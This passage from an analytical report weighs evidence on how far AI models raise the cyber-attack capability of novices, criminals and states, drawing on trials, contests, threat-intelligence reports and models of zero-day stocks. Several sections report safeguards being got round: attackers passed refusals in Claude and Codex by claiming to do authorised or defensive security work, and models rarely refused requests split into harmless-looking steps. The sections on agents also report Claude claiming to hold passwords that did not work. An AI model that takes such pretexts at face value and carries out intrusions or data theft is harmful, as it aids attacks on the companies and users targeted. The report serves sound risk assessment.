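The AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues describe this as "onboarding", meaning that the chatbot gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to keep going. A trial probably understates this benefit, because its participants have already agreed to spend hours on hacking. Outside the trial, a chatbot that makes the first step less daunting may also increase the number of people who try hacking, which is the N in the formula for expected harm.

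Safeguards also hindered the participants who had AI. Half of them met at least one refusal, and 40% of those who did had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the uplift from chatbots with safeguards on, used by volunteers who may not have known how to get around them.

Meta had run a smaller trial two years earlier with its own model, Llama 3 405B. According to *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 31 security experts and 31 other technical employees spent an hour on a hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different one with both a search engine and the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that neither group did significantly better with the model. Everyone used the AI second, so practice, tiredness or a harder challenge could have hidden or exaggerated its effect. The 31 non-experts were also technical staff at Meta, so they were not typical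 beginners.

### The same challenges with an agent

Anthropic's Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, later solved each of these challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Sperisen and colleagues used simple prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with hung processes.

This doesn't contradict the trial. A chatbot can suggest a command, but the novice has to run it in the right place, understand the error message and describe the problem accurately in the next prompt. An agent runs the command itself, reads the error and tries something else. RAND also used newer models, so we can't tell from its results how much the agent and the models each contributed.

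A university hacking competition offers some evidence on that question. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) followed 41 participants who had a chat assistant while they worked on 17 newly written challenges over 24 hours. The researchers also ran four agent frameworks, each with three different Claude models, on the same challenges. The best of these 12 combinations scored 4,900 of the 7,700 available points, enough for second place among the human teams, and cost $96.32 to run.

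Tang and colleagues concluded that the humans were often the bottleneck. Novices wrote vague prompts that left out necessary details, and some kept repeating a question in the hope of a better answer. The agents wrote their own prompts and avoided this problem. But the model mattered as well, since all the frameworks did similarly badly with weaker models. Both changes therefore probably contributed to RAND's second result. (Picking the best of 12 combinations flatters the agents a little, because an attacker wouldn't know in advance which to choose.)

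Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. They may well be right, but they didn't recruit new novices to check. Uplift is novices' success rate with the agent minus their success rate with existing tools. The trial's control group measured the second rate, which was close to zero on the harder chains. The retest didn't measure the first, because researchers set up and supervised the agent. Uplift on those chains would be about 90 percentage points if 90% of novices could get the agent running and leave it to work, but only about 10 points if 10% could.

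The researchers also knew that every challenge had a solution. A novice attacking a real company doesn't know whether the agent is stuck or the system is secure. Once, a model used progress that another model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about systems that their owners have only partly repaired after an attack. Because not every run started from scratch, the reported times and costs may be somewhat low.

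The targets in both RAND studies were passive. Nobody watched for intruders, cut off connections or changed passwords. Sperisen and colleagues think future tests need active defenders, since agents are close to solving everything in tests without them.

No published trial appears to have given late-2026 models to novices, but tests of the agents alone have become harder. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models completed AISI's simulation of the computer network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that AISI had hardened the network and, unlike the designers of a CTF challenge, had not planted a route through it for the models to find. The result strengthens the case that an agent can supply the skill a novice lacks, but it doesn't show how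 many novices could get such an agent to work for them.

### A reporter's six hours

In November 2026, a journalist with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a real software vulnerability in six hours (Otto, 2026, *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*). The flaw was in WPIDE, a WordPress plugin (add-on) that lets a site's administrator manage files and edit code. More than 40,000 sites use the plugin.

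One of the models, Gemini Flash 3.8, helped choose the target. Otto wanted software that people used but that thousands of researchers had not examined. The model suggested WordPress plugins, especially those that handle files. It then told Otto to install WPIDE, open its code and search for a particular piece of text. Otto didn't know what the text meant and followed the unfamiliar terms "like directions on a map".

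The search found a cross-site request forgery vulnerability. When an administrator logs in to a site, the browser stores proof of the login and sends it with every request to that site. If the site doesn't check where a request came from, an attacker can build a web page that makes the administrator's browser send a request the administrator didn't intend, and the site will carry it out. WordPress provides a token that plugins can use to prevent this.

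Otto submitted the flaw to a third party, which validated it 24 hours later, and it received a CVE number. The previous section's most serious doubt about beginners was that they can't tell a usable flaw from a false alarm. In this case, the third party made that judgment and found that the beginner was right.

Otto concludes that thousands of other people must be discovering that they can do the same. One success can't support that number. If 1,000 beginners try such a project and only one in 100 succeeds, ten of them find something, and one might write an article about it. The article would look the same if all 1,000 had succeeded. A reporter whose search fails is also less likely to publish the story.

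The case has no control either. Otto might have found the flaw without AI, by following a tutorial or using an ordinary scanning tool, though doing so within six hours would have been quick. Otto also covers cybersecurity for a living, and so knew what a vulnerability report was and where to send one.

Otto also did not set out to attack anybody. The article says the flaw was tested, but a test on one's own computer is not an exploit that works against strangers. Otto doubts the flaw will become famous.

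The type of target also matters. Help Net Security's *$20 per zero-day is already the WordPress plugin reality* describes an automated system that finds flaws in WordPress plugins for about $20 each. Otto's experience is good evidence that a beginner can now find flaws of this kind. It is much weaker evidence about well-examined software such as WordPress itself, where an experienced researcher found wp2shell.

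### Do beginners gain more than experts?

Some studies suggest that AI narrows the gap between weak and strong hackers by supplying skills the weak ones lack. Others suggest that it widens the gap, because strong hackers know what to ask for and can tell when the answer is wrong.

Che, Poveda and colleagues found evidence of narrowing in *Script Kiddie Uplift*. They designed eight attack tasks that a beginner might realistically attempt and divided each into steps. Then 38 novices made 101 attempts, some with AI-written code and some with only the internet. Those with the code got 0.88 steps further on average (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71) and did better on seven of the eight tasks. If the code made no difference, they would do better on at least seven tasks about one time in 28.

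A more cautious analysis of the same data, which compared the effects task by task, was inconclusive. It estimated a 59% chance that a randomly chosen person with the code would do better than a randomly chosen person without it. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, which includes 50%, the value that would mean no difference.

Among the people who worked both with and without the code, weaker performers gained most. Those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. This figure may overstate the benefit if the researchers ranked people by their scores without AI, because some of those at the bottom were having a bad day and would have improved anyway.

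The study also found that the models rarely refused when a person asked for one harmless-looking step at a time, even though they recognised safety concerns when the researchers asked about those concerns separately.

Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking competitions and sells training, has a much larger set of data. In November 2025 it ran a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *Stop Hiring Like It’s 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. It gives these advantages for the AI teams:

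| Teams compared | Solve rate, AI teams relative to human-only | Speed, AI teams relative to human-only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

The advantage AI gives in solving challenges shrinks towards the top of the rankings, while the advantage in speed grows. On this evidence, AI helps weak teams do things they otherwise couldn't and helps strong teams do what they already could, but faster.

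But the teams chose whether to use AI. A team that can connect an agent to its hacking tools is probably more skilled, or at least more motivated, than a team that signs up casually. Of the teams that attempted a challenge, 54% of the human-only teams solved nothing, compared with about 27% of the AI teams. Some of that difference may come from the teams' skill or motivation. Among teams that solved at least one challenge, the AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and the human-only teams solved 16%, which reduces the AI teams' advantage to a factor of 1.7.

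Self-selection was clear at the company's next big contest, in 2026. The people who brought AI help were those who needed it least, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams had accounts for AI agents, compared with 33 of the top 100. The company says this doesn't prove that the agents caused the strong results.

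The figure of 3.2 also depends on Hack The Box's method of calculating a ratio for each challenge and then averaging the ratios, which gives great weight to challenges that few humans solved. Suppose 5% of AI teams and 1% of human teams solve one challenge, a ratio of 5, while 60% of AI teams and 50% of human teams solve another, a ratio of 1.2. The average ratio is 3.1, but the average AI team solves only 1.27 times as many challenges as the average human team.

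The shrinking ratio doesn't show that experts gain little, either. A team that would solve 60% of the challenges unaided can't improve by more than 1.67 times, however good its AI is. Hack The Box also sorted teams by their contest results rather than their prior skill, so a beginner whose agent did brilliantly would count as elite. If the company took the top 5% of each group separately, the elite AI group contained only six teams.

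Percentage points and ratios again lead to opposite conclusions. The AI teams' advantage fell from 23.5 points on the "very easy" challenges to 14.2 on the "easy" ones, which were a grade harder, but the ratio rose from 2.2 to 3.4.

This contest is poor evidence that AI speeds up beginners. Accounts of it disagree about speed. According to the company's briefing, AI teams were 43% faster across all teams that solved something. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, they were slightly slower on average. *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that lower-ranked AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops. Slow teams that would have solved nothing without AI may also have lowered the AI teams' average speed.

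Other studies suggest that experience with AI can partly replace experience with hacking. Tang and colleagues found that participants who knew little about CTFs but a lot about AI got competitive scores, while some who knew more about CTFs but were new to AI solved few challenges. However, the groups were small, and the researchers measured AI experience by how many security challenges a person had already solved with AI, which partly measures hacking experience too.

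*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) describes the progress of one computer science student, also one of the paper's two authors, who had never tried hacking. Over almost a year, the student worked through beginner and harder challenges with an AI agent framework. The framework helped mainly by providing an overview of the field, structure and guidance, similar to the onboarding that RAND observed. The student already had about six years' experience of operating computer systems, and one volunteer can't represent all novices.

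Talos, Cisco's security research arm, examined prompt logs that attackers had left on various machines and concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. Skilled attackers built sophisticated systems, while unskilled attackers produced tools that technically worked but had few functions, and they couldn't do much to improve them.

One of the unskilled attackers wanted to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The attacker apparently knew little about programming but got a working tool from a chatbot, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions to use it with. After that, the attacker had to persuade the model to continue each time the tool needed repair, because they couldn't fix it alone.

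These findings are largely compatible because they cover different kinds of work. Che and colleagues measured steps completed on short tasks, where even a little help gets a beginner further. Talos looked at what people built over many sessions, where errors accumulate and somebody has to notice them. A beginner can therefore gain more steps than an expert and still pose less of a threat. For example, a beginner who gets from step two to step three of an eight-step attack with AI's help still can't complete it.

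Harm depends on how many people can now complete the task. RAND's retest suggests that agents have greatly increased that number for tasks like its challenges, regardless of which group gained more from the chatbots of 2025.

### From a bug to a crime

A beginner who has found a bug still has to choose a victim, deliver the attack, avoid detection and make money from it. To exploit Otto's flaw, for example, an attacker would need to find sites that run the vulnerable version of WPIDE, work out who administers them, and get one of those people to open a malicious page while logged in. That depends more on a convincing message than on coding skill. Chatbots can help write the message, but they could do that before they could find bugs.

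Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 of a low-skilled attacker's sessions with Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The attacker gave vague instructions such as "recon this", and Claude looked for exposed services, identified likely vulnerabilities, wrote exploits and collected data.

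The sessions document break-ins at at least 14 companies. Safeguards did little to prevent them. Claude blocked requests only nine times and Codex once, and the attacker usually got past the blocks by claiming to be doing authorised security work. In RAND's trial, half of the AI group encountered refusals.

The attacker was much worse at avoiding detection. He had copied the agents onto someone else's server, and the owner noticed, downloaded his whole working directory and gave it to the researchers. He had also asked Claude to help with his CV, which contained his full name and education, and had confirmed his home IP address to Claude.

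The attacker seems to have found making money the hardest part. Claude wrote reports that estimated the value of the stolen data, and he eventually got a list of ways to profit from it, including extortion and selling access. Most of the agents' refusals came at this stage. Nothing in the logs confirms that he earned anything, though the 14 companies still had to deal with the break-ins.

This case is stronger evidence than any competition provides that an unskilled person can attack real companies with AI. It doesn't measure how much AI helped him, because nobody knows how many companies he could have broken into with ready-made tools. The researchers also learned of him only because he carelessly left 1,000 sessions for them to read, which an equally unskilled but more careful attacker would not have done.

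Some attackers have far more ways in than they can use. In *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, Sanabria (2026) describes the 2016 theft of data from the taxi company Uber. Two criminals hired a programmer to test leaked passwords and got more than 100,000 working logins. They ranked the affected organisations by website popularity and attacked Uber. They had time to use only one other set of logins before they were arrested.

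Criminals in that position would have had little use for one more vulnerability, but would have benefited greatly from an agent that could work through the list, decide which accounts were valuable and copy the data. Anthropic reports that attackers' use of AI is spreading in this direction, from getting into a system to exploring it, gaining further privileges and moving to other machines. A count of the bugs that AI has found would not measure that kind of uplift.

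## Evidence on states and organised criminal groups

States and organised criminal groups already employ people to find vulnerabilities, and already have scaffolds, test machines and exploits from earlier work. AI is therefore more likely to make their attacks faster, cheaper or more frequent than to make new ones possible.

States and organised criminal groups are the attackers whose budgets and staff most resemble those of the defenders in published results. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost up to $20,000. On RAND's scale, that is at most 2% of the top budget for a crime syndicate's operation and 0.2% of the top budget for a leading state agency's standard operation. Both kinds of attacker have professionals who could triage the findings. A state with the same model could probably repeat the search, and in that sense a defender's result is better evidence about states than about other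 attackers.

Only the success rate with AI transfers, though, and a state's success rate without AI is high too. Much of its gain may come from cheaper exploits. Whenever an attacker uses a zero-day, the victim may notice, and the software's makers may then fix the flaw. Leaving aside the other costs of an attack, using the exploit is worthwhile when

> value of the target > r × C

where r is the chance that the attack exposes the exploit and C is the cost of replacing it. Take RAND's illustrative $500,000 for a way into Chrome, and suppose that r is 10%. The attacker would save the exploit for targets worth more than $50,000. If AI cuts the cost of a replacement to $50,000, any target worth more than $5,000 will do. The attacker could have broken into the smaller targets all along, so uplift per attempt is zero, but many more organisations are now worth attacking.

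### Obstacles for a well-funded attacker

A hostile intelligence service that wanted the capabilities of Mythos 5.2 would have to pose as an eligible organisation, steal access or wait for a comparable open-weight model, which has recently taken several months. A state on good terms with the developer may not need to do any of these.

Models on general sale are easier to get. The May 2026 edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), describes how two China-linked groups sought anonymous access in bulk. One tried a public script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. The other pooled Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a relay.

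Secrecy is a harder problem, because an American provider may be able to read what its users type. GTIG quotes a prompt from a group it calls UNC2814, which told Gemini that it had extracted a device's files and was looking for a way to take control without logging in. If Gemini had found one, Google could have warned the manufacturer. An agency that wants to keep its zero-days secret has good reason to run an open-weight model on its own machines, even if that model is some months behind.

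Finding a flaw is also only part of an operation. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026), from a company that sells intelligence about hackers, points out that attackers must still validate a flaw, build a reliable exploit and reach enough victims to make the effort pay. It expects only a small proportion of newly discovered flaws to become a threat. If discovery takes up a share s of an operation's time and AI makes discovery k times as fast, the whole operation becomes faster by a factor of

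> 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

If finding vulnerabilities takes 20% of an operation's time and AI makes that step ten times as fast, the whole operation becomes 1.22 times as fast. Even instant discovery would make it only 1.25 times as fast. A state that already has unused exploits would gain even less.

Many operations don't involve finding new vulnerabilities, and attackers have little need to find them while old ones still work. Recorded Future counted 215 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in the first half of 2026, of which 53 dated from before 2025 and 17 from 2020 or earlier. In the StrikeShark campaign, attackers used the same six tools with 13 different vulnerabilities, the oldest from 2016.

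This objection is weaker if AI also speeds up the rest of the operation, and most of the attacks that investigators have described involve more than finding bugs.

### What attackers have done with AI

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, Anthropic concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

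That percentage describes labour, not uplift. If staff time were the only limit, the same people could run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, and somebody had to check them. The group also relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, so a skilled team could have carried out the same attacks without AI, but more slowly.

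In early 2026, the evidence still suggested that attackers used AI much as office workers do, to save time. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described them using it to research victims, deceive people and write malware.

In May, GTIG reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Prominent criminals had planned together to use it on a mass scale. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for administering systems over the web. The tool's developer had written an exception into that check on the mistaken assumption that something could be trusted.

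The script works only for someone who already has a valid username and password. That would stop many beginners, but gangs often have stolen passwords in bulk, as the thieves in the Uber case did. A flaw that removes the second login check could let a gang break into thousands of accounts with passwords that were useless before. The same AI-assisted find can therefore be far more useful to a gang than to a beginner.

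GTIG worked with the tool's developers to disclose the flaw, and thinks that finding the exploit early may have stopped the criminals from using it. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably also interfered with its use. The case is good evidence that a gang can obtain a zero-day with AI's help, but weak evidence that the gang can profit from it.

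By September, attackers were delegating larger parts of their attacks to AI agents. CyberInsider describes a financially motivated attacker who used a multi-agent framework to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in under six hours. The Hacker News' *Claude Used to Automate Exploitation and Data Theft Across Multiple Victims* (2026) cites a report by Anthropic that attackers had used Claude for autonomous reconnaissance, exploitation and data theft. GTIG had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets.

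That changed in the November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes exploit_agent, a framework that GTIG found on an exposed server. The framework compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, looks for the flaw, writes an exploit and runs it, with no person involved. The thief used the same method against the companies that ran Harbour, but exploit_agent repeats it for one program after another.

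The server also held data from victims, but exploit_agent may not have stolen it. Markovic (2026), in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, reports that the server also had scripts for guessing passwords and installing backdoors, and that a comment in the configuration file described exploit_agent as a "pilot". The comments were in Russian, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education sites. Neither fact establishes whether the operator worked for a state, for a criminal group or independently.

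Riley reports GTIG's view that attackers may find n-days a more efficient use of AI than zero-days, because a patch narrows what the model has to examine. If so, the defensive results that make headlines don't measure the skill more useful to attackers. Glasswing's totals come from searches of whole programs, whereas exploit_agent starts from a published fix. ExploitBench is closer to exploit_agent's task.

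### Frameworks that anyone can download

Other attackers use frameworks built for penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems. One of these, Cairn, takes a target and a goal and coordinates AI agents that look for a way in. According to Riley, GTIG saw an attacker use it during an intrusion against the US aerospace sector. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) reports further breaches with Cairn. The FBI issued an alert in November about a similar tool, ARTEX, which attackers had used since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals and others.

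The closest match to a defender's result comes from attacks on universities that Amazon uncovered. Paganini (2026), in *Cairn AI Framework Used in Autonomous Zero-Day Exploitation*, reports that the AI agents found a zero-day and gained full control of a system without human guidance. Zorz (2026), in *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks*, describes what appears to be the same case and reports that the flaw was in a medical imaging app and that the agents had first failed for a day.

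A specialised medical app has probably had much less scrutiny than Firefox or OpenBSD, so the find doesn't show that these attackers can match Project Glasswing. The day of failed attempts may matter more, because a person might have given up and moved to an easier victim, while an agent can keep trying for little more than the cost of computing.

Anybody can download Cairn, so its use doesn't show that an attacker is skilled. Defence and semiconductor companies are natural targets for spies, but an ambitious beginner could attack them too. Stronger evidence of state interest comes from GTIG, which found signs that a China-linked group was building its own framework, probably for espionage.

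The security company VULONE reports in *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* that a single China-linked operator ran 66 AI-driven operations in 16 days, about four a day, and reached 48 systems. One operation may reach several systems, so 48 in 66 isn't a success rate. Ordinary scanners could already probe far more targets, so how much AI helped the operator depends on how much of the work after probing the agents did.

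For now, the frameworks also "trade stealth for velocity", as GTIG puts it in Markovic's account, and leave traces that help defenders catch them. This is a small problem for a gang that needs a few hours to copy a company's files, but a much bigger one for an intelligence service that wants to read the company's mail for years. The frameworks of late 2026 therefore probably help criminals more than they help careful spies, although GTIG expects the frameworks to become stealthier.

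### How investigators know that an attacker used AI

The script in the May case had detailed help menus, textbook formatting and explanatory comments like those in a tutorial. It also included an invented score on CVSS, the standard scale for rating a flaw's severity. Criminals have little reason to rate the severity of their own exploit, so a model very probably wrote the script.

It is less certain that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a model to write the script. GTIG has high confidence that AI helped both to find the flaw and to write the script. It notes that language models are good at spotting contradictions between what a programmer intended and what the code does, while fuzzers look for crashes. But human auditors also find such contradictions.

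Exposed servers are a second source of evidence. GTIG learned of exploit_agent this way, and *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) reports more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels that were probably part of malicious operations. These panels showed how attackers chose targets and directed the agents. The same search also found many panels that seemed to belong to legitimate testers, so counting every panel as an attacker's would exaggerate the threat.

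An AI provider's logs are the most detailed source because they record what the attacker asked for and what the model did. But each provider sees only how its own models are used. Exploit_agent was connected to several frontier models and to others that ran locally, so no single company could have seen all its work.

All these methods are more likely to detect careless attackers than careful ones. A careful attacker can delete the comments, lock the server and run an open-weight model that sends nothing to a provider. Suppose 100 careless and 100 careful groups use AI, and investigators detect 20% of the careless groups and 1% of the careful ones. They will know of 21 groups, 20 of them careless, although half of the groups using AI are careful. The best state hackers are probably among the undetected groups.

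John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told SiliconANGLE that for every zero-day traceable to AI there are probably many more. That seems likely, but the known cases can't show how many. A lack of public cases is also weak evidence that a leading state gets no help from AI.

Even proof that attackers used AI wouldn't show that the attack needed it. In September, Hultquist said we can assume that all attackers now use AI in some capacity (ITPro, *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*). If that is right, investigators will find traces of AI both in attacks that depended on it and in attacks that would have succeeded without it, and they won't be able to tell the two apart from the traces alone.

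Estimating uplift requires some idea of what a group could do before it used AI. GTIG gives some indication of this for APT45, a North Korean group that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and test exploits for them. GTIG judged that the resulting arsenal would be impractical to manage without AI. That judgement is about the volume of exploits, and APT45 could presumably have built any one of them by hand.

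### The British ratings, then and now

These are the NCSC's ratings from January 2024 in full, for the following two years:

| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | Less-skilled hackers and criminals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other trickery and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
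| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving between machines | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift" on the agency's scale. A "realistic possibility" means a chance of roughly 40% to 50% on the yardstick that British intelligence analysts use. The table puts organised crime and capable states in the same column, so it can't show whether their gains would differ.

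The NCSC gave exploits low ratings because it thought AI would need good exploit data to be useful in advanced attacks, and that perhaps only highly capable states had collected enough malware to train a model that could evade detection. Attackers have since obtained commercial and open-weight models that write exploits, so they don't need to collect the data themselves. The agency had also called it a realistic possibility that expertise and data would matter less as better models spread.

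Some skilled criminals may well be selling AI tools to novices, as the agency expected, but attackers got Cairn and ARTEX for free from the penetration-testing community. A gang that wants to sell such a tool now has to offer something better than the free ones.

Two of the ratings look too low for late 2026. The rating of "minimal uplift" in exploits no longer fits organised crime after the May zero-day. The same rating for moving between machines was already doubtful in 2025, when AI agents did some of that work in the espionage case Anthropic reported. The ratings for highly capable states are the hardest to update because there is the least public evidence about them.

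The NCSC's 2025 assessment did not include the table. The agency judged that AI-assisted vulnerability research and exploit development would likely be the most significant development, and that AI was highly likely to improve zero-day discovery for skilled attackers who could adapt models or build their own. But it considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks unlikely before 2027 and expected skilled people to stay involved.

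The attacks on universities seem to contradict that forecast, unless they don't count as "advanced", which one could reasonably argue. According to Markovic, the frameworks that attackers use can find and exploit simple vulnerabilities, while an advanced operation might need to stay hidden in a well-defended network for months. Still, people have stopped being part of the process sooner than the agency expected.

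By autumn 2026 the NCSC was describing AI mainly as increasing the quantity of attacks. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (NCSC, 2026) says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Richard Horne, blamed old, long-tolerated vulnerabilities for the danger and said that AI had not created new ways to attack. In December the NCSC took a more urgent tone, titling a blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability*.

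In early November, according to Martin, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in discoveries. The Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Exploitation did rise by some counts, however. Recorded Future's count of 215 exploited vulnerabilities was 34% higher than a year earlier, and Markovic reports that GTIG counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Neither count separates attacks that used AI from those that didn't. These figures are consistent with exploitation growing, but more slowly than discovery.

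## What disclosure and patching do to attackers' opportunities

When a defender finds a flaw and releases a patch, attackers can no longer use the flaw on any system that installs the patch. But the patch also shows them where to look on systems that haven't installed it.

In the Harbour story, before the security firm found the missing password check, a spy agency that already knew about it could have robbed all 10,000 companies, while a thief who didn't know about it could have robbed none. A month after the patch, 4,000 companies still run the old version, and both attackers can rob those. Because of the patch, the agency has lost 6,000 targets and the thief has gained 4,000. Attackers who already know of secret flaws therefore lose the most from defenders' discoveries, while those who know of none lose nothing and may gain.

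How much the thief gains depends on how fast the thief can exploit the flaw and how fast companies patch it. Suppose the same proportion of the remaining companies install the patch each day. A thief who needs 30 days to turn the patch into an exploit will find 4,000 companies still exposed, while one whose AI does it in a day will find about 9,700. AI can therefore more than double the number of possible victims without finding any new flaws. If every company installed the patch within hours, the same AI would add almost no victims.

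### The attacker's stock of zero-days

Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, models an attacker's arsenal of secret flaws as those the attacker has found, minus those that defenders have also found. Searching used to take so much skilled labour that each side covered only a little of the world's code, and two small, independent searches rarely find the same flaw. Chauvin calls this "sparse sampling". AI makes "dense sampling" possible, which means searching nearly all code. If defenders eventually find every flaw, attackers will have no zero-days left.

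If there are N flaws, attackers find a of them and defenders independently find d, then each of the attackers' flaws has a d/N chance of being on the defenders' list. On average the attackers keep

> a × (1 − d/N)

Suppose there are 1,000 flaws. If attackers find 10 and defenders find 50, attackers keep 9.5 on average. If AI raises those numbers to 500 and 900, attackers keep 50. Defenders now find 90% of all flaws instead of 5%, but attackers keep about five times as many as before because their own search has improved even more. If defenders find 990, attackers keep 5.

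If both sides find the same share p of the flaws, the attackers' stock is 1,000 × p × (1 − p). It grows until each side has found half of the flaws, peaks at 250, and then shrinks. AI could therefore help attackers for a while even if it eventually leaves them with nothing. Chauvin also expects defenders to win in the long run after a difficult 2026 and 2027, but attributes the difficulty mainly to people being slow to install patches.

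The model assumes a flaw is gone once defenders find it, although maintainers may take months to fix it. It also assumes all flaws are equally useful, although one flaw in Chrome would be more useful to an attacker than 50 in obscure plugins.

### How often searches overlap

The two searches may not be independent. This table gives the attackers' remaining stock for the same three cases, with the most and the least overlap that the numbers allow:

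| Attackers find | Defenders find | Most overlap | Independent searches | Least overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 500 | 900 | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 500 | 990 | 0 | 5 | 10 |

Chauvin guesses that attackers and defenders who search the same code with the same model would find many of the same flaws, which is good for defence. Attackers who rely on open-weight models a few months behind the frontier may find little that defenders with stronger models have missed.

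But attackers can choose where to look. Public reports show which parts of open-source programs fuzzers have covered, and Chauvin notes that attackers concentrate on the rest. With AI, they could likewise choose software that no defender has scanned, such as the specialised medical app in the university attacks. This tactic becomes less useful as defenders cover more. Once defenders have found 990 of the 1,000 flaws, attackers can find at most 10 new ones, however well they choose where to look.

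Most figures on rediscovery describe defenders duplicating each other's work. In The Register's *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation says roughly 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates, which he attributes to AI. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the Linux flaws OpenAI announced in November.

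When 30% of defenders' reports are duplicates, defenders may already know about much more than 30% of the flaws an attacker finds. Suppose that ten teams independently search for the same 1,000 flaws and each finds 80. Their 800 reports describe about 566 different flaws, so 29% of the reports are duplicates. If an attacker searched in the same way, defenders would already know about 57% of the flaws the attacker found, because any of the ten teams could have found them. The real figure could be higher or lower, since some flaws are easier to find than others and attackers may deliberately look elsewhere.

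Overlap also has a downside for defenders. If defenders often find the same flaws as each other, attackers can find them too, including those not yet patched. Slow patching is therefore more dangerous when searches are more alike.

### How many flaws remain

Chauvin estimates that Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws there. The reasoning is that nobody had searched most of this code before, and that severe flaws are often easy to spot for someone reading the right lines.

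The Linux kernel seems to be an exception. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system that found and checked 948 flaws in the kernel and wrote patches for them, at a total cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Each flaw lets someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. Fikar's *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře* reports that the model found about five times as many such flaws as OpenAI's July model had, although maintainers had kept patching the kernel in the meantime.

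A third of OpenAI's finds were already public. If its search was independent of everyone else's, this overlap suggests that other people had found only about a third of such flaws in the kernel by then. The calculation ignores flaws that maintainers had already fixed, so it doesn't directly contradict Chauvin's estimate. But it does suggest that defenders were still far from the point where attackers run out of flaws to exploit.

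Defenders are fixing more vulnerabilities. TechSpot (2026) reports that each release of the kernel now fixes nearly 2,000 CVEs, after several years at about 500. Each fix also gives attackers a clue to flaws in systems that haven't been updated. Chauvin points out that many industrial machines and household devices rarely or never receive updates, and that organisations commonly have backlogs of tens of thousands of unfixed vulnerabilities.

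AI-assisted attacks would continue even if attackers had no zero-days left. Chauvin distinguishes writing exploits, which requires a flaw, from breaking into a live network, which an agent may manage with stolen passwords or a misconfigured server. Chauvin expects network break-ins to remain a problem for much longer.

### Exploitation in the first half of 2026

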